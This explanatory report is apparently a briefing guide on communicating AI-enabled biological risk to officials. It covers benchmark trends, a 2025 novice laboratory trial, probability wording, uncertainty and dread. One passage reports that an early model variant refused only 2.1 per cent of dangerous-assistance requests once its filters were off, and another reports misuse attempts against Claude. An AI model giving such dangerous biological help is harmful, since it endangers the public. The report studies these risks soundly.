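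Human experts may revise their forecasts too slowly, though, which would make another revision in the same direction a reasonable guess. The second experiment tested this explanation by telling 243 Americans that the forecasts came from either a scientist or a computer model. About 73 per cent extended the scientist's trend and 68 per cent the computer's, a difference that was not significant. The expectation that human experts revise too slowly therefore explains little of the effect.

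The researchers suspect that people confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the thing being forecast. If the sea itself had risen because ice was melting, it would make sense to expect a further rise. A briefing on AI can include both kinds of change. A higher test score reflects a change in the models, and developers are still working to raise scores, while an expert's new risk estimate reflects a change in the expert's opinion. Several experts lowered their estimates after the 2025 trial, and an official who hears this may expect, without good reason, that they will lower them again next year.

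How likely an event feels also depends on whether its probability has been revised up or down. Sam Maglio, a marketing researcher, and his co-author Polman found that a 30 per cent chance felt more likely when it had risen to that level than when it had fallen to it. The University of Toronto's *What’s the likelihood of THAT happening?* gives the example of a rain forecast that goes up from 20 per cent or down from 40. According to Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, the effect held for topics from climate change to male birth control pills, and it also influenced choices. At a farmers' market, a small upward revision in the chance that an expensive wine was defective led people to pick a much cheaper and worse one.

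In an experiment on landslide warnings, researchers told 78 Norwegian students about three mountains now rated yellow, or moderate. One had been green, one red and one yellow all along. When asked which mountain's inhabitants would worry most, 61 per cent chose the one that had been green and 28 per cent the one that had been red. But when asked where a landslide would surprise them more, the students split almost evenly between those two. The rise from green to yellow seems to have affected how much worry they expected more than how likely they thought a landslide was.

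For a forecast of tomorrow's rain, it should not matter whether the last revision raised or lowered the chance. But an official writing a rule that takes a year or more to come into force needs to know which way the risk is moving, because the rule should fit the risk at the time it takes effect. The briefer should therefore include the trend, and the difficulty is keeping it from replacing the current level of risk in the official's mind.

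In one of the five experiments, researchers gave 210 Americans earthquake risks for invented cities. In one city the risk had risen from 20 to 35 per cent, in another it had stayed at 40, and in a third it had fallen from 60 to 45. People who saw only one city were about equally worried whichever one they saw. People who saw all three worried least about the city with the lowest current risk, even though that risk was rising. Seeing the levels together made people take them into account, much as seeing programmes side by side helped the federal employees in Toma and Bell's study. But in every condition most people still expected the trend to continue, and the most common guess was a further change of 15 points, the same size as the last one.

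The participants were all students, online workers or members of the public, and those in the five experiments saw invented forecasts with almost no supporting reasons. The researchers note that people may have used the old figure because they assumed it was there for a purpose. An official reading a briefing would assume the same, so this weakness in the experiments is a reason to expect the effect in practice.

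### Biology scores in late 2026

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has the clearest recent record of any biology test. It has 322 questions on practical laboratory problems and an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. In April 2026 SecureBio scored a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 52.0 per cent, higher than any expert who had taken the test. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, the newest OpenAI model scored about 61 per cent.

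That is a rise of nine points in about seven months, but only about three of them came between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model also did modestly better on a test about human pathogens and worse on two others, covering molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio calls the changes mixed and sees no distinct step up. An official shown only the virology scores would probably expect the next model to gain several more points.

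SecureBio also combines several tests into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, a SecureBio article, reports that the index has clearly risen across model generations and advises policymakers to expect the rise to continue. It also argues that biology will follow cybersecurity, where a model's hacking ability took governments by surprise. It concedes an important difference, since a model can attack software directly but biological harm requires someone to do physical work. A reader commenting below the article rightly asked how anyone would prove that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory.

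These figures measure what a model can do when it answers, which may be more than the public can get from it. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with some safeguards off and left refused questions out of the score. When refusals count against a model, some newer models score below older ones in the same family. Safeguards can also weaken between versions. With the external filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent of requests on one test of dangerous assistance, while previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. An official deciding on safeguards therefore needs to know both how models' abilities are changing and how much help the public can get from them.

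Averages hide another problem. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. In its usual form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The same improvement in ability can look small on a test of easy questions and large on a test of hard ones. If *a* is 1 and a model's ability rises from 4 to 5, its chance of answering correctly goes from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent on an easy question, with *b* at 0, and from 27 to 50 per cent on a hard one, with *b* at 5.

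Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter most for real risks. An average that includes many easy questions will therefore understate recent progress. The link to real risks is theoretical because experts chose those tasks by reasoning about threats, without evidence that doing well on them leads to success in a laboratory.

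OpenAI's BioBasicsBench comes closer to everyday laboratory work. Its 100 tasks give the model raw material such as microscope images and instrument readings. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports scores of 66.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 43.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a larger gain than any in the virology scores, but GPT-6 Astra still made elementary mistakes. In one counting task, it missed some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12 per cent too high. OpenAI warns that a higher score does not mean a model can make reliable judgments in the laboratory.

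### Where the novices went wrong

The reanalysis of the 2025 trial by SecureBio and RAND connects the test scores to what people did. Rodriguez and colleagues studied the on-screen step of the DNA assembly task, in which participants chose their materials and method. The team picked this step because success depended on it, an LLM should have been good at it, and the notebooks showed what each participant had used. They judged each participant by their last recorded attempt.

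| Stage reached by the LLM group | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used a workable combination | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 41% |

Multiplying the shares gives 16 per cent, the group's success rate on this task. The shares can also be used to estimate roughly what better advice could have done. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That is 32 per cent of the group, compared with 18 per cent of the people who had only the internet.

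This calculation is generous, because it applies the upper estimate of 41 per cent to everyone and assumes that nobody would have ignored or misunderstood correct advice. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Only 18 per cent of the LLM group produced the virus, so no more than 18 per cent could have completed all three tasks unless AI also helped more with virus production.

### From higher scores to more uplift

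The argument from rising scores to rising uplift holds only if higher scores mean better advice, better advice leads novices to better choices, and those choices lead to finished work.

The reanalysis supports the first link, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices. The study of written and computer tasks showed that novices can get correct answers out of a model when it has them. A repeat of the trial with current models would therefore probably show more uplift than the original, at least on the task with the errors.

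The case against starts with the tests' record. Models were already outscoring most virology experts before the trial began, so anyone who used those scores to predict a large gain on its main outcome was wrong. According to the reanalysis, the scores missed particular errors, but today's scores could be missing others. Because success requires every step, one weak step can keep the overall success rate low however much the others improve.

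Other evidence points to a gap between how models perform on a computer and in a lab. DeepTech describes a test called AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which seven models designed experiments and automated equipment carried out 4,079 of them. Some tasks involved mixing solutions to match a target colour. GPT-5.5, whose pre-release version had beaten every expert on the virology test, scored 90.74 when it optimised recipes in a simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. Poor manual technique can't explain the drop, since machines did the handling. In 20 runs the equipment had begun to dispense slightly wrong amounts of liquid, and the models got back on target in only 12. The test shows that a model that does well in simulation can have trouble with real measurements. Because it covered chemistry with no human in the loop, it is weak evidence of how well the model would coach a beginner.

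The gap can change, however. OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. After six rounds and more than 36,000 tested recipes, the system had cut the cost of producing protein to about 40 per cent below the previous best. Models can evidently make progress in a laboratory with that much feedback, which a novice working alone does not have.

Ordinary science shows a similar pattern. In a survey of 637 scientists from the Google and MIT report that Hall describes, about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said they had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The shift means that AI speeds up the earlier stages more than laboratory work, not that it gives no help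 in the laboratory. But if physical work is holding back trained people with equipment, it probably holds novices back too.

On balance, the scores are a good reason to expect somewhat more uplift than in 2025, but they are a poor guide to how much more. Researchers could gather part of the missing evidence at low cost. Novices chose their materials on screen, so researchers could give current models to new novices and count how many make a workable choice, without needing a laboratory. If most still chose badly, the case for inferring more uplift from the scores would lose its best support, while a full trial would be easier to justify if most chose well.

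### Giving the result and the trend together

Here are two short versions that a briefer might be tempted to use:

> "A trial found no significant uplift, but it used models that are now out of date."

> "Models do well on biology tests, but a trial showed that this doesn't help novices in the laboratory."

Both begin with something true, and in both the word "but" invites the listener to forget it. The second also turns a result about mid-2025 models into a general rule. A fairer version gives each finding its own date and explains what connects them:

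In a trial in the summer of 2025, 4 of 77 novices using AI models completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. Since then, models have scored higher on several biology tests, and they no longer make some of the mistakes that misled people in that trial. Today's models may therefore help novices more than those of 2025 did, but only a new trial would show how much more.

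"Since then" orders the findings by time without ranking them. The statement gives the counts for both groups side by side, which the earthquake experiment suggests will help readers take in the level. It leaves out the virology scores because an official who reads "61 per cent, up from 52" is likely to extend the trend and read it as a forecast of uplift.

Later briefings will have to revise the wording, and they should give the cause of each revision. A new trial showing that more novices succeed with newer models would be new evidence about AI. But when Rodriguez and colleagues raised the success rate for the hands-on step from 21 to 41 per cent, the change came from rereading notebooks from 2025. An official who sees only the two figures could easily mistake the increase for a year's progress in AI.

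## Stating probability and confidence when both are poorly known

How likely something is, how good the evidence is and how much experts disagree are separate facts, and a single probability gives only the first. An estimate of "a 10 per cent chance" that the next trial will find a large uplift might rest on 20 earlier trials or on one. The experts behind it might all have said 10 per cent, or half might have said 1 per cent and half 19. Poor evidence is a reason for officials to fund research, while disagreement is a reason to ask what the experts disagree about, which with uplift is mostly how far good advice can replace practical skill.

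### Words with numbers attached

American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, as Sherman Kent, who worked on the government's intelligence estimates, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*. An estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled, because his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what chance they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

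Kent drew up a short table of phrases with odds attached. He kept the word "possible", unmodified, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that the table gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent conceded the point about readers and gave up trying to get a fixed vocabulary adopted.

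The present US standard, a directive known as ICD 203, does fix one. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines seven bands of probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, also has seven terms, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The same probability gets different names on the three scales:

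| Probability | Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | probable (63–87%) | very likely (80–95%) | likely (66–100%) |
| 35% | probably not (20–40%) | unlikely (20–45%) | about as likely as not (33–66%) |
| 15% | falls between two terms | very unlikely (5–20%) | unlikely (0–33%) |
| 0.3% | below the lowest term (2–12%) | below the lowest term (1–5%) | exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |

The bottom row matters most for biological risk. None of these scales can distinguish between rare catastrophes with very different probabilities. Even the IPCC's lowest term covers both a 1-in-200 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic, and those two probabilities should lead to very different policies.

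### Keeping confidence apart from likelihood

US analysts can also state high, moderate or low confidence in a judgment. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to a 2019 National Intelligence University paper, that rule followed complaints from senior readers who could not tell the two apart, but the confusion persisted, partly because agencies used different criteria for confidence.

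The paper also shows that probability and confidence are linked. According to the paper, it is nonsensical to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment, since weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. Very low probabilities are partly an exception, because most particular catastrophes are rare in any given year. Someone who knows little about AI and biology can still reasonably call an attack in 2028 improbable.

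The IPCC bases confidence on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how far experts agree (low, medium or high). Its authors may state a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they give a confidence level where they can. If the underlying processes are poorly known, they describe the evidence and agreement and explain what the outcome depends on, without assigning a confidence level or probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues also rule out using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the IPCC has not updated the scheme since 2010, although IPCC authors applied it inconsistently and the differences between its scales remain unclear.

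Under this scheme, a briefing on uplift would state some claims more precisely than others. For novices using mid-2025 models, it would include a range, the interval around the 2025 trial's pooled estimate. It would describe current models as likely to help more than earlier ones, with no reliable estimate of how much. The chance that someone uses AI in a successful attack would be rated "limited evidence, low agreement".

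### How readers understand the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. One group had the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

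| Term | IPCC meaning | Answers in the right range, with the table | Answers in the right range, with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. People were least accurate on the extreme terms, partly because those terms cover narrow ranges. Including numbers in the sentence helped, but more than half the answers for every term were still wrong. Budescu recommends printing a range every time a term appears and moving the boundaries to match ordinary usage.

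People whose estimates err towards 50 per cent will overestimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. An official who hears "very unlikely" may imagine a chance many times larger than the briefer means. The participants were members of the public, but the State Department's planners, who were experienced readers of intelligence, also misread Kent's phrase.

Wording can also change what people believe about the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, that compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability". Participants thought that outcomes described in negative terms had less scientific consensus and less evidence behind them, although both kinds of term conveyed the same probability. The effect was weaker when the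 projected values were higher than participants expected. These findings are a reason to tell officials that there is "a small chance, about 3 in 1,000" of an outbreak instead of calling one "unlikely".

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Briefers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a sentence such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

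Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments and found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range lowered trust in the source by a negligible 0.03 and the sentence by 0.21. The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw versions of a real article. Giving unemployment as 3.9 per cent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made the figure seem less certain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians.

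Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people in 12 countries. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports that a range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not significantly affect trust in its source, while the unquantified sentence slightly lowered both. In a British follow-up that included forecasts of deaths, the range had no significant effect on either. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in some studies ranges suggested honesty and competence to between 25 and 49 per cent of people, and dishonesty and incompetence to between 8 and 20 per cent.

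Readers should rely less on an imprecise figure, so a small fall in trust is often the right response. The bigger worry is that they hardly notice the imprecision. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range, people did not find the number significantly more uncertain. This fits the neglect of variance that Vivalt and Coville suspected among officials. Estimates of biological risk can differ a hundredfold, a far wider spread than any range in these experiments. A briefer should therefore give the range and explain what its width means, for example that it includes both no effect and a doubling.

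### What forecasters expected from the 2025 trial

The best data on expert disagreement about uplift come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete the trial's three core tasks. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

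| Median forecast | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the table is only weak evidence that forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of virology. The overall medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points and a risk ratio of about 2.3. The trial makes a gain that large very unlikely, but it did not rule out that risk ratio.

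Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Laboratory accidents counted as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and the estimates moved much closer together.

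Parry and colleagues think the extra information built consensus. They may be right, but the forecasters saw the results and their peers' answers together, so we can't tell how much of the convergence came from conformity rather than learning. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. The survey's first round collected estimates this way, so officials should see its wide range as well as the later, narrower one.

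Forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent of the LLM group and 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded. Given that fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. This could easily be misreported as "AI doubles the risk of a pandemic", but the higher estimate depends on a result that few of the forecasters expected. Their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030, and three-quarters of them expected no more than about 15 per cent in 2030. Following the IPCC's advice on conditional findings, a briefer should report separately how likely the fivefold uplift is and how it would change the estimated risk.

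### Whether to give a number at all

The main argument for numbers is that people can check and compare them. Kent's board discovered its disagreement only when someone asked for odds, and if the virologists had predicted that LLMs would be "quite helpful", nobody could have measured how far off they were. An official choosing between biosecurity and other spending also needs estimates that can be compared.

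The argument against giving numerical probabilities is that they can imply knowledge nobody has. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts of advanced AI can't list all the harms that might occur, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning without a complete list. Intelligence agencies have had trouble with numbers too. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in two of its main report series in January 1976 and later dropped the experiment.

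Forecasts of an outbreak are also much harder to check than forecasts of a trial. The probability of ten years without an outbreak is 97 per cent if the yearly chance is 0.3 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 0.7 per cent. A decade without an outbreak would therefore barely help anyone decide which estimate was better. Forecasters can build a track record on nearer questions, such as the result of the next trial, but a good record there doesn't prove that they can judge rare disasters.

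Carpenter and colleagues still see a use for numbers. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks for a federal programme. Righetti's model similarly gives numerical estimates for one narrowly defined kind of attack. Such estimates can be badly wrong, but others can see which assumption to dispute.

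On balance, it is better to give the probability as a number, with its range and source. Officials given only words will supply their own number, and Budescu's results suggest that it will be too close to 50 per cent. For a risk of a few in a thousand, that error could easily be larger than the disagreement among experts.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Here is the kind of sentence that Kent was complaining about:

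> "There is a serious possibility that AI will help someone cause a pandemic."

A calibrated version, based on the forecasting survey, could be:

After seeing the results of the 2025 trial, forecasters and specialists put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, including laboratory accidents, at about 2 in 1,000. The evidence for this figure is limited because it rests on judgment and only one large trial of novices. The experts also disagree. Before they saw the results and each other's answers, the middle half of their estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. They would roughly double their estimate if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, but few of them expect that by 2030.

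The new version makes a different claim from the old one, because the survey had no question about how much of the risk comes from AI. If the official wants that figure, the briefer has to say that it can't be taken from the survey.

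## Speaking about a threat that people dread

An official who hears that a very large human-caused outbreak has a 2 in 1,000 chance will probably remember the outbreak better than the number. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest, and how fear changes people's use of probabilities.

### How psychologists measured dread

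Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, introduced the usual method of having people rate technologies on numerical scales. *Rating the Risks*, a later article by the same three psychologists, describes how students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and experts ordered 30 activities and technologies by risk. They scored the safest item 10 and the others in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky.

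The experts' scores followed annual deaths so closely that the researchers concluded that, for experts, risk meant annual deaths. Lay people's scores were only moderately related to annual deaths. The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts thought it much safer.

Participants also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it can kill many people at once. Lay people and experts gave similar ratings, and both saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. But the experts' risk scores had no relationship to any of the nine characteristics, while the students' and League members' scores could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. For nuclear power, almost 40 per cent of respondents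 expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths in the worst credible accident.

Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis to look for a few dimensions underlying them. They found two, which Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987) calls dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science.

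The 30 items did not include terrorism. *Psychometric and Demographic Predictors of the Perceived Risk of Terrorist Threats* (Mumpower, Shi and colleagues, 2013) reports a 2009 telephone survey of 924 US adults about four kinds of attack. A poisoned water supply was the closest of the four to a biological attack. A deliberate epidemic has nearly all the qualities that raise both scores, and AI adds novelty, so an AI-assisted epidemic probably belongs at the extreme of both dimensions. This is an inference from the theory, as none of these studies measured it.

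### When the odds stop mattering

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested how fear affects the use of probabilities in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. These were the median answers:

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
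|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The average loss from the penalty is 20 cents at a 1 per cent chance and $19.80 at 99 per cent, and people's payments were fairly close to those amounts when only money was at stake. For the shock, a risk 99 times as high raised the payment by less than half.

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, named this tendency and argued that it also affects regulation, because frightened voters demand action against unlikely harms. His experiment asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students read a gruesome description of the cancer. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173 per cent with the plain description (from $71 to $194) and by 81 per cent with the gruesome one (from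 $133 to $241). The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment supports the theory only weakly.

A fair objection to the shock experiment is that a shock and a $20 penalty may not be equally bad. A study by Pachur and colleagues, described in Makani et al. (2024), addressed this. Swiss students first said what they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss, and the researchers used each student's answers to match these emotional outcomes with unemotional ones. Makani et al. list the study among several laboratory studies in which people made worse decisions about emotional outcomes.

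People struggle with small probabilities even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Estimates of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in the forecasting survey varied by a factor of 200, and an official who hears only one may react much as they would to any other.

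In an experiment by Kip Viscusi, people who received conflicting information from government and industry about a risk gave more weight to the alarming account, whichever side it came from. An official who hears a range of estimates may therefore remember only the highest, so the briefer should give the median as well.

### Extra deaths on the road

Dread can also push people towards a greater danger. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that about 1,600 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because people drove instead of flying. That is about six times the death toll of 256 aboard the four hijacked planes.

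Gigerenzer calculated a baseline by averaging the number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, then adding nine a month because the figures for early 2001 were slightly high. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline, or 1,595 more deaths at 1.06 deaths per fatal crash. Growth in miles driven also rose, from 0.9 per cent in the first eight months of 2001 to 2.8 per cent in the last three, and it rose most on rural interstate highways, where people make long journeys. Both effects faded after about a year. Gigerenzer cautioned that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

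Several researchers have challenged the estimate, and nobody knows how many of those killed on the roads would otherwise have flown. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, summarise the main criticism, by Su and colleagues, that the growth in driving in late 2001 was normal because American driving had grown by an average of 2.91 per cent a year since 1970. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. A comment, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, discusses whether national totals can support a conclusion about individual choices.

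A later state-by-state analysis, which Ayton and colleagues also describe, supports Gigerenzer. Driving in the last three months of 2001 rose by 27 miles per person per month, compared with an average rise of 10 in the same months of the previous five years. Road deaths rose most where driving had risen most, and closeness to New York did not explain the pattern. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and time trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's monthly estimate for the same period. Extra road deaths seem likely, but their number is very uncertain.

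People's reactions also depended on what they could do instead. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports that after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, Spaniards avoided trains but there were no extra road deaths. Ayton and colleagues found that after the July 2005 London bombings, underground journeys fell 7.1 per cent below the predicted number and cycling rose 10.6 per cent above it. In the second half of the year, 214 more cyclists than predicted were killed or injured, while car casualties did not rise.

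An official who fears an AI-assisted attack might make a similar substitution by taking money from preparations for natural epidemics or supporting restrictions that slow vaccine research. Briefers can reduce this danger by explaining what each precaution would displace.

### The anthrax letters and the smallpox campaign

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence grew from well under $1 billion in the 2001 financial year to several billion dollars a year. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers against smallpox in case someone used it as a weapon, although he said the government had no information that an attack was imminent. Officials hoped for up to 500,000 volunteers in the first stage. By the end of 2003 about 39,000 civilians had received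 the vaccine.

Dread of smallpox was enough to start the vaccination campaign, but it did not persuade most of the health workers to get vaccinated. The vaccine had known side effects, and some people developed heart inflammation during the campaign. The workers had to weigh a personal risk against the threat of an attack whose probability nobody had stated.

Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) reports that Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser listed the screening of mail for anthrax among overreactions to vivid but very unlikely risks. They did not say what the government should have done. Another criticism is that the growth of research on dangerous pathogens could itself add to the risk by giving more people access to them, since the FBI attributed the anthrax letters to a researcher at an Army laboratory.

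The case for the spending is that a single successful attack with a contagious disease could kill far more than five people. Some of the money also helped develop a newer smallpox vaccine, which became the main vaccine in the 2022 mpox outbreak. That does not show that the whole programme was worth its cost, but it suggests judging its parts separately. Vaccine research can help against natural outbreaks even if no attack comes, whereas screening mail for anthrax helps only if someone mails it again. Safeguards on AI models are closer to mail screening in this respect, so the case for them depends more on the probability of misuse.

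Public knowledge lagged behind public concern. Kristen Alley Swain analysed 833 US news stories about the anthrax attacks and found few risk comparisons and little specific advice. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed 532 adults and 50 teenagers a year after the attacks for *Evaluating the Success of Terror Risk Communications* (2003). Although anthrax is not contagious, 47 per cent agreed that it spreads easily from person to person. Only half correctly agreed that the smallpox vaccine can work after exposure.

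### Whether dread is irrational

Slovic and others argue that the public is not irrational about risk, because people also care about things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether the victims accepted the risk and whether the hazard could cause a catastrophe. Swimmers choose to swim and enjoy it, while the victims of a deliberate epidemic would not have chosen their risk. A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year and one with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing a million have the same expected deaths, but only the second could overwhelm every hospital in a country.

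Sunstein accepts that people reasonably care about painful deaths and unfairly distributed risks, but argues that much of the disagreement between experts and the public comes from probability neglect. Both positions fit into one expression:

priority = probability × deaths × *w*

Here *w* is the extra weight someone gives to a death because it was involuntary or part of a catastrophe. Slovic's argument can justify a high *w* but not ignoring the probability, because at any fixed *w* a risk ten times as likely should get ten times the priority. An official who says that bioterrorism deserves more attention than its expected deaths suggest may be making a defensible value judgment, but one who would accept the same costs whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 is probably making a mistake.

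Sunstein allows an exception when nobody can assign a probability. It may then be sensible to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Although estimates of the probability of AI-assisted attacks are poor, maximin may give little guidance on them, because restricting AI could also have a terrible worst outcome, such as delaying a treatment during a natural pandemic. Experts' estimates also differ only within limits, and even a wide range of probabilities is more informative than none.

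### Choosing the words

Sunstein describes an experiment in which people would pay more for flight insurance covering "terrorism" than for insurance covering every cause of loss, although the second policy includes the first. The word "bioweapon" may have a similar effect on a briefing's audience. It would also misdescribe the 2025 trial, which used only a harmless virus. A briefer should therefore name the measured ability when reporting a result, and name the weapon once, to explain why that ability was measured. Leaving the weapon out would hide the reason for the briefing.

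*What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina reposted by Portside, similarly sets out what AI speeds up, such as reviewing research, alongside the laboratory work that people still have to do. It also lists five cases in which Anthropic found people using Claude for work related to biological weapons, and banned the accounts. The article names the agents involved, and many readers will remember those names better than the point that follows, that Claude helped with knowledge but did not remove the need for physical work. The number of cases and the company's response are more useful to an official. They show that people have tried to misuse the models, but not how close anyone came to a weapon.

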